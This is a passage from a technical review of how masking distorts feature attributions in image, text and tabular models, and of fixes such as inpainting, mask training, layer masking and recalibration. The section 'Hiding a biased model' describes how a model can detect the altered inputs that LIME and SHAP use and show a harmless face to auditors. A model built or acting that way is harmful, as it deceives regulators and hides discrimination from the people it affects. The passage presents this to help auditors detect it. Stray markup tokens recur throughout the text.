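Hase and colleagues also trained BERT on masked texts. This version was up to 22.9 points more accurate on such texts than ordinary BERT, which suggests that the remaining words often contained enough information but that ordinary BERT failed to use it.

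### A tumour that remains visible

Sridhar and colleagues describe a vision transformer fine-tuned to detect tumours in brain scans. It correctly labelled one scan "tumour", both when the whole scan was visible and when only some of the relevant patches were. When the researchers covered irrelevant patches with black, it switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking shifted predictions towards "healthy" even when the researchers left the central patches uncovered, where a tumour was most likely to be.

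This bias can lead to high scores for the wrong parts of a scan. If covering an empty patch at the border lowers the probability of a tumour, occlusion gives that patch a positive score for "tumour". In selected examples, LIME gave less weight to border patches after Sridhar and colleagues corrected the model's outputs for the bias.

The case also shows that vision transformers can have missingness bias, at least when the software blacks out patches instead of leaving out tokens. Built-in support for missing data does not guarantee less bias. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, can process a table with empty cells, but on two medical datasets it had more missingness bias when cells were left empty than when they were filled with column averages. Sridhar and colleagues write that it is not known how the bias depends on the model's architecture and the variety of its training data.

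### The outline of the mask

A mask's outline can reveal what it covers, as with the cow-shaped hole in the noise. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this on photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. They covered the main object with a mask that followed its outline exactly. They then cut the same mask into quarters and moved each one to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask had the same colour and area, but its shape was no longer informative and it usually left parts of the object visible.

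Accuracy should therefore be clearly higher with the broken mask. If it is only slightly higher, the outline of the intact mask probably helped the model to identify the object. For sunglasses and obelisks, the gap was much smaller with black or grey masks than with layer masking. Colour may have contributed, since many sunglasses are black and many obelisks are grey. For T-shirts, the gap could be negative, meaning the model did better when the whole shirt was hidden behind a shirt-shaped mask.

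If the prediction stays the same when the sunglasses are covered, someone might wrongly conclude that the model recognises them from the surrounding face. Masking can also make the surroundings look less useful to the model than they are. With a black mask over a prairie grouse, the model often predicted "black grouse", and it classified covered bee-eaters as kites or vultures, so its accuracy on these birds fell.

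Training a model on images that contain the mask colour does not fully solve the problem. Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated the test on a ResNet-50 whose training images included grey patches. It was far more robust to grey masks in general, but for classes such as sunglasses its predictions still seemed to depend on the mask's outline.

Square patches reveal less about an object's shape because they do not follow its outline, but scattered squares resemble a crossword. The superpixels that LIME often uses avoid the regular grid but tend to follow the edges of objects, and so reveal more of their shape.

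### The choice of replacement value

The replacement value can change an attribution even when the model gives sensible outputs for every input. Suppose a model's output is $a + 3b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the brightness of two patches on a scale from 0 to 1. In one image, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$. Occlusion scores the patches 0.9 and 1.2 when the replacement value is black (0), so the second ranks higher. When it is mid-grey (0.5), the scores are 0.4 and −0.3, so the first ranks higher.

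Both attributions are correct. The first measures how the image differs from a black one, and the second measures how it differs from a grey one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found, for Integrated Gradients on image classifiers, that each baseline implies a different assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing, and that changing the baseline can substantially change how the attribution looks. Disagreement between replacement values therefore does not prove that the model is extrapolating badly.

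Jain and colleagues found a disagreement too large to dismiss in this way. They ran LIME with eight replacement colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the rankings agreed little more than random rankings would. A user who picked one colour would have got a heat map that mostly reflected that choice.

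For the transformer, the rankings agreed perfectly when the researchers left out tokens, but only because the colour no longer had any effect, so this agreement is not evidence that the scores are right.

### Hiding a biased model

A developer can also exploit the difference between real and altered inputs on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagine a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and knows that regulators will inspect it with LIME or SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values that includes KernelSHAP. The company combines a biased model $b$ with a harmless model $h$:

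$$e(x) = \begin{cases} b(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data,} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To decide which model to use, the company trains a detector on real rows and altered copies of them. For SHAP, it makes the copies by replacing some values with typical ones from the dataset. For LIME, it adds random noise to every value, which is how LIME alters tables but not images. Either way, many copies contain combinations of values that no real person has, so an ordinary classifier can learn to recognise them.

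A model can be built to make biased decisions about real applicants but switch to a harmless model for altered copies of their data. LIME and SHAP calculate their scores almost entirely from altered copies, so they mostly describe the harmless model. Slack and colleagues built such models for datasets on reoffending, crime in US communities and credit. On real data, the models' decisions depended entirely on race or gender, but the models looked harmless under both methods.

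The trick is possible for the same reason that $g$ can match $f$ on real rows and differ from it on other inputs. A regulator should therefore not treat a clean attribution as proof that a model is fair. Comparing decisions for real people of different races or genders is a better check here, because the combined model must still discriminate on real inputs to serve the company's purpose.

### Is it still the model's behaviour?

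One objection is that the scores are still accurate. If confidence drops when the software removes a word, this model does respond to the change in that way, however strange the new sentence is. In the two-column example, $g$ returns −10 for the input (0, 1), so its scores of 11 and −10 are accurate. Hase and colleagues accept this objection. They add that asking how the model would have responded if masked inputs had been familiar is asking about a different model with different training data.

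They reply that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model has learned to treat as evidence. Where there were no training data, the model's output depends heavily on the random seed and design choices, which nobody intends the attribution to describe.

One example is a model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a placeholder always produces the same input, which never occurred in the fine-tuning data. Suppose two versions of the model, trained with different seeds, both give a word a score of 0.7, but one gives the placeholder 0.2 and the other gives it 0.8. The word's attribution is then 0.5 in the first version and −0.1 in the second, even though both versions gave the word the same score.

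This reply is persuasive for the placeholder and for $g$, although Hase and colleagues argue from what people can be expected to assume and did not survey anyone. It is less persuasive for the crossword effect. ResNet-50 learned from real crosswords that a grid of black squares indicates a crossword, so its response to a masked photograph does reflect its training data. The score is misleading here because the mask adds evidence of its own, while the attribution method treats the change in output as the effect of removing something.

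The objection is correct, but it limits what we can learn from the scores. They describe what the model would do if a patch turned black or one column changed alone, which is useful to a developer who expects faulty cameras or typing errors. If someone mistyped a height in inches, the output of $g$ would change by ten times the error, while the output of $f$ would not change. But $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every patient whose two heights are recorded correctly, so a doctor who wants to know why the model made its prediction for such a patient learns nothing from the difference between the two attributions.

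## Filling the gap with plausible content

The attributions for $f$ and $g$ differ only because masking creates rows in which the two columns are unequal. One fix is to replace a removed feature with a value that fits the rest of the input, such as a height in centimetres that matches the visible height in inches. Several values may fit equally well, so the software averages the model's outputs over a number of them.

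Suppose a classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph, and the software hides the cow's head. A generative model fills the missing area in four plausible ways, and the classifier then gives "cow" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. The average is 0.7, so the head's occlusion score is 0.2.

### Conditional and independent replacement

Let $x_S$ be the visible features and $x'_{\bar S}$ the values that fill the gaps. Conditional replacement draws these values from the distribution of the missing features given the visible ones:

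$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'_{\bar S} \sim p(x'_{\bar S} \mid x_S)}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big].$$

Independent replacement ignores the visible features and copies the missing values from a random example in the dataset:

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'_{\bar S} \sim p(x'_{\bar S})}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big].$$

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates independent replacement with a handwritten digit. Keeping some of its pixels and taking the rest from other digits produces a jumble that nobody would write. Conditional replacement avoids such jumbles, but it requires the distribution $p(x'_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$, which nobody knows for real photographs or sentences. The methods below differ mainly in how they approximate this distribution.

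In the two-column table, each column determines the other. If just one column of the row (1, 1) is visible, the only plausible value for the other is 1, and both models return 1. If neither is visible, the software draws whole rows from the table, and both models return 0 on average. Whichever column is revealed first therefore raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each column has a Shapley value of 0.5 for both $f$ and $g$.

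Frye and colleagues show that, in general, two models that agree on all realistic inputs get the same conditional Shapley values, because the calculation never runs them on any other inputs. The scores no longer depend on behaviour that the training data did not determine. However, the second column now gets half the credit for $f$'s output, even though $f$ does not use it. Occlusion with conditional replacement gives both columns zero, because the software can reconstruct either one from the other.

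### Repainting photographs

Inpainting models fill a hole in a picture with content that suits its surroundings. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, built one called LaMa into LIME. Their version, LILI, still hides random superpixels and fits a linear model, but fills the hidden areas with LaMa instead of a flat colour. On a photograph of a band-aid, LILI ranked the band-aid first, while LIME failed to do so with any of the eight rules they tried for choosing the flat colour.

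They then compared LILI with ordinary LIME, which fills each superpixel with its own average colour, and with LIME-G, which uses an older inpainting model called DeepFill. Except in the first row, the figures for the two inpainting versions come from runs in which the holes extended 5 pixels beyond the superpixels on every side.

| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real photographs | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
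| Saliency score (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.65 | −1.73 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (1 is perfect) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 9.0 | 12.4 |

The first row gives the distance between 50,000 masked copies and 10,000 real photographs, measured with the internal features of InceptionV3, the classifier being explained. DeepFill's copies were further from real photographs than the flat-coloured copies were, so using a generative model does not guarantee realism. A short distance also doesn't show that the method removed anything, because an inpainting model that perfectly restored every hidden object would score close to zero.

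For the saliency score, the software crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the top-scoring regions, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. A low score means a small crop was enough for a confident prediction. LILI did best with a 3-pixel margin, at −1.82. The gain over LIME's −1.63 is modest, since scores for the middle half of the 100 test images spanned more than one point.

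Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, produce more convincing fillings than LaMa. Lindl and colleagues did not use one because diffusion models are slower and LIME typically needs 1,000 masked copies per explanation. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes a method that uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to remove or replace objects and backgrounds in drone images. Lindl and colleagues consider this method too computationally demanding to scale.

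Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) introduced LIME-G in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. As an example of the problem it was meant to fix, they show a classifier's probability for "freight car" falling from 0.832 to 0.003 when LIME greyed out parts of the background, although the car was still there. The classifier labelled about 20.5% of 100,000 of LIME's grey copies as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). With inpainted copies, the labels were spread almost evenly across its classes. This is good evidence that plausible filling reduces missingness bias.

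The evidence that inpainting improves the heat maps is weaker. Agarwal and Nguyen tested how well the maps located the main object in ImageNet photographs. Inpainting reduced the error from 41.9% to 38.95% for occlusion with a sliding patch, and from 28.05% to 26.55% for LIME. It made almost no difference for their version of Meaningful Perturbations (24.4% against 24.03%).

Agarwal and Nguyen also found LIME-G more consistent than LIME across random seeds, whereas Lindl and colleagues found the opposite. Their methods differed. For LIME, Agarwal and Nguyen replaced superpixels with grey, and they used 500 copies and compared whole heat maps. Lindl and colleagues used average colours, which may disturb the classifier less, and compared the rankings of the top ten superpixels. They suggest that inpainting makes scores less stable because the content of one hidden superpixel depends on which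 others are hidden.

### Searching for a region to repaint

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, combined inpainting with the search for a single informative mask. Their method, FIDO, gives every pixel a probability of staying visible, starting at one half, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of random masks from these probabilities.
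2. Let an inpainting model fill the hidden pixels of each copy.
3. Run the classifier and compute the log-odds of the class.
4. Adjust the probabilities so that the class keeps a high score while fewer pixels stay visible.

The probabilities after 300 batches are used as the attribution, and computing them took about a minute on a single graphics processor. Inpainting gave a saliency score of −0.021, which was better than 0.836 with average colours and 0.766 with blurring. But its error in locating objects was higher, at 57.0%, compared with 53.1% with average colours and 51.6% with blurring. Chang and colleagues reply that a small region can be enough for the classifier, and that it need not match a box that a person drew around the whole object. This is fair, but it also means that a better location score in other experiments is weak evidence of faithfulness.

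FIDO can also search for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. Chang and colleagues preferred to search for the smallest region sufficient for the prediction, because searching for a region to remove produced more artefacts. Agarwal and Nguyen preferred removal. When they kept only a bird and used DeepFill to fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. DeepFill was trained to fill holes from their surroundings, and here most of the surroundings were missing.

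### Words from a language model

For text, a language model can supply the replacements. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) proposed averaging over possible replacements for each token instead of setting it to zero. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) used the same idea. Its method hides one word, draws 100 substitutes from the language model BERT and averages the classifier's output over the resulting sentences.

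In one example, a classifier correctly labels the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Deleting "forced" has little effect because the rest of the sentence is still negative, so ordinary occlusion gives the word a low score. BERT's substitutes for "forced" include "familiar", which leaves the probability of a negative review near 1, and "warm", which reduces it to 0.0007. The average probability across the substitutes is much lower than the original, so "forced" gets a high score.

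The low output for "warm" is odd, since a film that is warm, familiar and thoroughly condescending still sounds bad. The substitution revealed a weakness of the classifier on a grammatical sentence, which deletion missed. But "warm" is also a strange word to put before "condescending". Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that a language model can produce correct sentences that make no sense for the task, and that some of its sentences are not even correct. They also compute the standard deviation of the output over the substitutes, which shows how sensitive the classifier is to that position, whatever the original word was.

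They compared their scores with those from deletion on three tasks. The average correlation was 0.60 for deciding how two sentences relate, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The last figure is probably low because deleting a word often breaks the grammar of a correct sentence, while a good substitute preserves it. The choice of replacement therefore affects the scores, but these correlations don't show which scores are more faithful. The earlier comparison by Hase and colleagues had uneven results, but it is some evidence against averaging over substitutes.

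### Shapley values on realistic inputs

For Shapley values, a filling model must handle almost any pattern of gaps. Aas, Jullum and Løland estimated conditional distributions for this purpose in 2019, but Frye and colleagues write that such techniques do not scale to complex data. They offer two alternatives.

One option is a generative network that learns to compress complete rows into a short code and rebuild them. A second encoder learns to predict the code from the visible features alone. The software samples codes from this encoder and turns them into complete rows. The same generator can serve every model trained on those data.

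The other alternative skips the filled rows. A new network $h$ receives only the visible features and learns to predict the output of $f$ on the complete input, by minimising the average of

$$\big(f(x) - h(x_S)\big)^2.$$

An average minimises squared error, so the best possible $h(x_S)$ is exactly $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. This approach needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generator for the same precision, but it requires a new network for each model. It was also more accurate in all four tests. On handwritten digits, for example, its squared error was 0.0121, against 0.0257 for the generator and 0.0448 for independent replacement.

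Frye and colleagues also built a test with a known answer. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 numbers. In 99% of them, all the numbers were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the rest, the outliers, the first five numbers took the opposite value from the other fifteen. A detector identified the outliers perfectly, so a correct attribution should give the five highest scores to the first five numbers. With independent replacement, a quarter of the attributions failed when noise was very low and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement failed far less often.

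The errors arise because independent replacement mixes rows near 0 with rows near 1, which creates new outliers. The demonstration is clear, but the conditions were ideal. The researchers knew the true distribution and sampled from it directly, so they did not test a learned filling model.

### Should an unused feature get credit?

Conditional replacement gives the second column 0.5 even though the model does not use it. Janzing and others argued in 2019 that this is wrong, because an attribution should measure the effect of changing an input, regardless of what usually accompanies it, and changing $x_2$ alone never changes the output of $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi raised a similar objection to conditional Shapley values, which can give credit to features that the model does not use. The guarantee of a zero score for features with no effect does not apply here, because under conditional replacement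 $x_2$ affects $v(S)$ by revealing the value of $x_1$.

Frye and colleagues reply that a model's responses to unrealistic inputs are a poor guide to what it uses, and that independent replacement can hide a bias. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for any change in output when only the entry for sex changed. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Conditional replacement gave sex similar scores in both versions, but independent replacement gave it a score of zero in the fine-tuned one.

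Whether that zero is a mistake depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether the network still responds to the sex column gets the correct answer from independent replacement. A regulator who wants to know whether predictions vary with a person's sex, possibly through other columns, learns more from conditional replacement. But a high conditional score does not prove discrimination, because it could come from a legitimate column, such as working hours, whose values differ between men and women.

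Conditional scores can say more about the data than about the model. If a classifier's probabilities are exactly right, $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is simply the true probability of the class given the visible features, whatever the classifier does internally. Frye and colleagues checked this on a survey of drug use by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 combinations of ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with its conditional score in the original model. Chen and others summed up the choice in the title of a 2020 paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

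One compromise is to treat strongly correlated features as a single feature. If the software always replaces both columns together with values from the same row, the columns stay equal. The pair then gets a score of 1 for both $f$ and $g$, with either kind of replacement and without a filling model. However, the columns no longer have separate scores. Another compromise is to compute both attributions and look at where they disagree. For $f$, the change from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) shows that the second column gets credit only because it predicts the first. For $g$, the independent scores of 11 and −10 are a warning that the model is extrapolating.

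### Objects that come back

Lindl and colleagues found that LaMa could restore the object it was meant to remove. In a photograph of rose hips, the superpixels left thin traces of the fruit around the edge of the hole. LaMa rebuilt the hips from these traces, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. When the researchers widened the hole by 8 pixels, LaMa filled it with background and the confidence fell sharply. But a wide margin also covers parts of neighbouring superpixels, and on the 100 test images LILI's average saliency score was worse with an 8-pixel margin than with no margin.

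Chang and colleagues expected their attributions to improve as generative models improved. But LaMa made no mistake in painting the rose hips. A rose hip is the most plausible content given the traces, so a perfect filling model would paint one too. The low score correctly shows that the hidden area added little to what the rest of the picture already revealed, but a user could easily read it as evidence that the classifier ignores rose hips.

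Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much evidence remains after filling by removing the bird from 1,000 photographs and filling the space in four ways. A classifier still named the correct species in 26.4% of cases after blurring, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise. Inpainting therefore removed more evidence than grey did, despite looking far more natural. The remaining 8.9% may include photographs where inpainting restored the bird, and others where the classifier guessed the species from the habitat.

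### When the filling model lacks data

A model that fills in missing values learns what is plausible from examples, and these may be scarce in the same places as the classifier's. Suppose a table has 17,464 people, as in the earlier lung-cancer dataset, and only yes-or-no columns. If ten columns are visible, about 17 people on average share each combination of answers, and the software can copy the missing values from them. With 15 visible columns, the average falls to about one person for every two combinations, so a learned model has to guess from people with similar answers. Sarpong and Commey describe having to model the conditional distribution as the trade-off for avoiding unrealistic inputs.

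A model borrowed from another domain fills gaps with content that is plausible for the data it was trained on. LaMa was trained on pictures of places and celebrities' faces, so it may not fill gaps in a chest X-ray realistically. Even a model as large as Stable Diffusion fails to capture some of the finer distinctions in ImageNet. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), which uses Stable Diffusion to test attributions, therefore restricts the test to selected classes. Shapley values and RISE regularly hide more than half of an image, but the paper fills at most half because Stable Diffusion often just adds another object when the holes are larger.

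Small errors in the filling can also bring back the original problem, in which two models that agree on every real row get different attributions. Suppose the filling model has learned only that the two columns are close, and fills in 0.9 for the hidden column when the visible one is 1. The Shapley values for $f$ are then 0.55 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.5 and 0.5. For $g$ they are 1.55 and −0.55, because $g$ multiplies the gap of 0.1 by ten.

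Neither Frye and colleagues nor the inpainting experiments varied how much data the filling model learned from, but a simple case illustrates the effect. Suppose the two columns are normally distributed with the same average and spread as before, but a correlation of only $\rho$. When the second column is 1, the best guess for the first is $\rho$, and the conditional Shapley values of $f$ for the row (1, 1) are $1 - \rho/2$ and $\rho/2$. If the true correlation is 0.5, the second column should get 0.25. An analyst who estimates the correlation from 2,000 rows will usually get a score between 0.23 and 0.27. With 20 rows, the score could easily be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.39, even though $f$ is known exactly and never uses that column.

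## Retraining or recalibrating the model for masked inputs

A filling model makes masked copies look more like the training data. A developer can instead leave the copies unfilled and adapt the model to them. The options are to train the model on masked copies, change how its layers handle missing patches, or correct only its outputs. Training takes the most computation, and correcting the outputs takes almost none.

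### Training on masked copies

To train a model on masked inputs, the software hides a random selection of features in each example, keeps the correct label and updates the weights as usual. After enough examples, the model learns to handle inputs with black squares or placeholder words. Hase and colleagues used this method to make BERT more accurate on masked texts. Madsen and others applied the idea in 2024 to masked language models, whose original training already included a placeholder for hidden words.

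Jain and colleagues retrained both their image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a transformer, with half of the patches missing at random. As they blacked out more of each image, the retrained ResNet-50 kept its original predictions much longer than the standard one. For the transformer, they left out tokens instead of blacking out parts of the image, and it behaved about the same with or without the extra training.

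With the usual training loss, the best output for a masked copy is the true probability of each class given the visible features. Conditional replacement gives the same value when a classifier's probabilities are exactly right, so mask training can in principle produce the same scores without a filling model. In the two-column table, a flexible enough network would learn to return 1 for the row (1, 1) when either column is visible, whether the developer started from $f$ or from $g$. Each column would then have a Shapley value of 0.5 in both cases, but only because training had turned $f$ and $g$ into the same third model.

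Mask training also prepares a model only for masks like those it has seen. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that retraining takes a lot of computation and may be infeasible if the masks vary a lot in shape. Their test with sunglasses showed that a ResNet-50 trained on grey patches could still use information from a mask's outline.

### Leaving patches out

A vision transformer can process an image with missing patches without retraining. Its attention layers update each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, and the weights always add up to one. Removing a token redistributes the weights over the remaining ones, so the model doesn't need a black square in place of the missing patch. However, the transformer was trained on complete sets of 196 tokens, so a set of 50 is still unusual, and only experiments can show whether the model works well on it.

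Jain and colleagues tested this by removing the patches that LIME ranked highest. In the same test on ResNet-50, the model's own ranking had done no better than a random one. The transformer's predictions changed fastest when patches were removed according to its own ranking, and next fastest with the ranking from the same architecture trained with another random seed. ResNet-50's ranking and a random one had little effect. LIME's ranking therefore reflected something specific to that transformer. However, the test removes patches in the same way as LIME does, so it cannot reveal a fault that both share.

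Patch dropping only works on whole patches, so it cannot exactly hide an object with an irregular outline. It also requires access to the model's code.

### Keeping a mask out of a convolutional network

A convolutional network cannot leave out patches in this way. Layer masking, the technique that Balasubramanian and Feizi developed, works around this without changing the weights. At each layer, the software does the following:

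1. Set the hidden cells to zero, then fill a narrow strip along the edge of the hole with averages of the neighbouring visible cells.
2. Run the layer's filter.
3. Mark an output cell as visible if at least one of the input cells behind it was visible.
4. Pass the result and the updated mask to the next layer.

The strip prevents the filter from reacting to a sharp edge between the picture and the zeros. Each hidden cell in the strip takes the average of its visible neighbours, so neighbours of 60, 70 and 80 give it a value of 70. Near its end, ResNet-50 averages over a 7 by 7 grid of cells. If only 20 of these are visible, layer masking divides their sum by 20 instead of 49. Dividing by 49 would make the result less than half its usual size.

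Balasubramanian and Feizi removed half of the patches at random and kept accuracy above 70%. They also tested which parts of the technique matter, averaging accuracy over all levels of masking and several ways of dividing the image. Black pixels gave an average accuracy of 0.388, layer masking without the strip gave 0.450, and the full technique gave 0.560. Applying the technique only to roughly the first half of the network gave 0.510, which is 71% of the full technique's improvement over black pixels. One likely reason is that the third step shrinks every hole a little at each layer, so small holes have mostly closed by the middle of the network.

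Layer masking also improved LIME. To test its rankings, the 20 top-ranked patches in each of 512 photographs were covered with grey. A better ranking should leave the model with lower accuracy. Accuracy was 0.334 when LIME had used layer masking, compared with 0.609 when it had used grey patches and 0.701 when it had used black ones. The test itself used grey, so it did not favour layer masking.

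Layer masking requires the developer to adapt every type of layer in the network, which is impossible for a model available only through a company's servers. Even with layer masking, ResNet-50 was less robust than transformers.

### How overconfidence distorts the scores

Before a classifier gives probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities:

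$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Recalibration adjusts the logits and leaves everything before them unchanged.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, worked out what poor calibration on masked copies does to attributions. They define the value $V(S)$ of a set of features as the reduction in the model's average loss when it sees those features instead of none. The loss for one input is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct class. They prove that

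$$V(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

The first term measures how far the output for a fully masked input is from the true class frequencies $P_Y$. The middle term is the mutual information between the output and the correct class $Y$, which measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the class. The last term is the calibration error on copies that show only the features in $S$. If the model is perfectly calibrated on every masked copy, only the mutual information is left.

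Suppose half of all scans show a tumour, and a model gives a tumour a probability of 50% when every patch is masked. With just one patch visible, it always predicts either "tumour" or "no tumour" with 99% confidence, but is right only 80% of the time. The first term is zero, the mutual information is 0.19 and the calibration error is 0.43, so the patch has a value of −0.24. The patch looks harmful even though it helps the model predict correctly. If the model gave the same answers with 80% confidence, the value would be 0.19.

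This theorem concerns averages over a whole dataset. For a single input with $d$ features, Decker and colleagues compare the attribution $\phi$ with $\phi^*$, the one that a perfectly calibrated model would give. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\|\phi - \phi^*\|^2 \le 2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8 \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error for any set of visible features. The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. For 95% certainty, the square root alone is 4.9. Shapley values calculated from probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so the left side can never exceed 4 anyway. The square root also stays the same however well someone calibrates the model. The case for recalibrating single explanations therefore depends on experiments.

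### A temperature for each level of masking

The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number $T$. A value above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. In the tumour example, $T = 3.3$ would reduce the confidence from 99% to 80%. Developers usually choose $T$ on ordinary inputs, and that value may not suit masked ones.

ReCalX, the method that Decker and colleagues propose, uses a different temperature depending on how much of the input is hidden:

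1. Divide the possible shares of hidden features into ten equal ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%.
2. For each range, make ten random masked copies of each of 200 labelled examples.
3. Choose the temperature that gives the lowest average loss on these 2,000 copies, using the true labels.
4. When computing an attribution, look up the temperature for each masked copy and divide its logits by it.

They tested this on ImageNet, with the hidden pixels set to zero. The table gives the largest calibration error across all levels of masking. SigLIP classifies images by matching them with text.

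| Model | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

For ViT, a single temperature chosen on ordinary images increased the error. The error usually grew with the share of hidden pixels, but ResNet-50 was worst when little was hidden, so a fixed rule for raising the temperature would not have worked either. On tabular data, the reductions in error varied more, from 6.9% to 92.3%. A few hundred labelled examples were enough for most of the improvement.

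The evidence that the attributions improved is less direct. After recalibration, scores changed less when the researchers altered an image slightly. For LIME on ViT, this sensitivity fell from 1.498 to 1.155. But low sensitivity does not prove faithfulness, since a method that gave every image the same scores would have zero sensitivity. An earlier paper, Decker, Tresp and Buettner's *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), compared the scores with the regions that people consider important. For DenseNet, the rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240 with Shapley values and from 0.193 to 0.210 with LIME. Closer agreement with people is weak evidence of faithfulness, as is a better score for locating objects.

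Tests on tabular data are more convincing. On an electricity dataset, removing the three columns that ReCalX ranked highest and retraining the model raised its loss by 33%, compared with 24% when the top three columns from the original ranking were removed.

ReCalX can introduce a small artefact. Suppose two classes have logits of 2 and 0, and revealing one more patch moves the masked copy into a range where the temperature is 1 instead of 2. The probability of the first class rises from 0.73 to 0.88 even if the patch leaves the logits unchanged, and Shapley sampling attributes the difference to the patch. Averaging over many orders should spread these jumps fairly evenly over the patches, but with few orders they add noise.

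### Correcting a tilt towards one class

Temperature scaling cannot correct the brain-scan classifier that switched to "healthy" when software covered irrelevant patches. If a masked scan has a logit of 1 for "tumour" and 3 for "healthy", dividing both by a temperature of 2 gives 0.5 and 1.5. This lowers the probability of "healthy" from 0.88 to 0.73, but the prediction stays the same because no positive temperature changes which logit is larger. Adding 3 to the tumour logit raises it to 4, which changes the prediction to "tumour".

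MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, can learn this kind of correction. It replaces the logits $z$ of a masked copy with

$$u = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $m$ columns, and $b$ is a list of $m$ numbers, one for each class. Such a map is called affine. It includes temperature scaling as the special case in which $b$ is zero and $W$ multiplies every logit by $1/T$. The other entries allow it to raise one class, lower another, or make the score of one class depend on that of another.

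To fit the map, the software runs the unchanged model on a collection of inputs and on masked copies of them. If the model assigned the clean input to class $c$, the loss for its masked copy is

$$\ln \sum_k e^{u_k} - u_c.$$

MCal fits $W$ and $b$ by minimising the average loss. The target is the model's own prediction for the clean input, so MCal, unlike ReCalX, needs no true labels.

Any local minimum that the fitting reaches is a global minimum, whatever values it starts from. The first term of the loss is convex in $u$ and the second is linear, so their sum is convex in $u$. The logits $z$ are fixed during the fitting, so $u$ is an affine function of the entries of $W$ and $b$. A convex function of an affine function is convex, and so is an average of convex functions, so the average loss is convex in $W$ and $b$. The best map is not unique, since adding the same number to every entry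 of $b$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Convexity also doesn't guarantee that an affine map is enough to remove the bias.

The same formula shows why MCal corrects the balance between classes. The derivative of the average loss with respect to $b_k$ is the average corrected probability of class $k$ minus the share of inputs that the model assigned to class $k$ when they were clean. This derivative is zero at the minimum, so on the fitting data the average corrected probability of "healthy" equals the share of clean scans that the model classified as healthy. A single temperature does not adjust each class separately.

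The bias depends strongly on how much of the input is masked, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting one map for each masking rate and using the map whose rate is closest to that of the masked input. They fitted 16 maps for images and 10 each for text and tables. With four classes, as in the brain-scan data, a map has only 20 parameters.

### Tests on eight medical datasets

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on images, text and tables. For brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and images of breast tissue (BreakHis), they used the vision transformer ViT-B16 and masked parts of each image with black patches. For two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, they used the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced words with a placeholder. For three tables, they used XGBoost and replaced values with column averages.

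The next table shows missingness bias by their KL measure, where lower is better. Retraining used inputs in which each feature was missing with probability one half. "Built-in" means that the model ignored missing features by design, through blocked attention in the transformers and empty cells in XGBoost.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Retrained | Built-in | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
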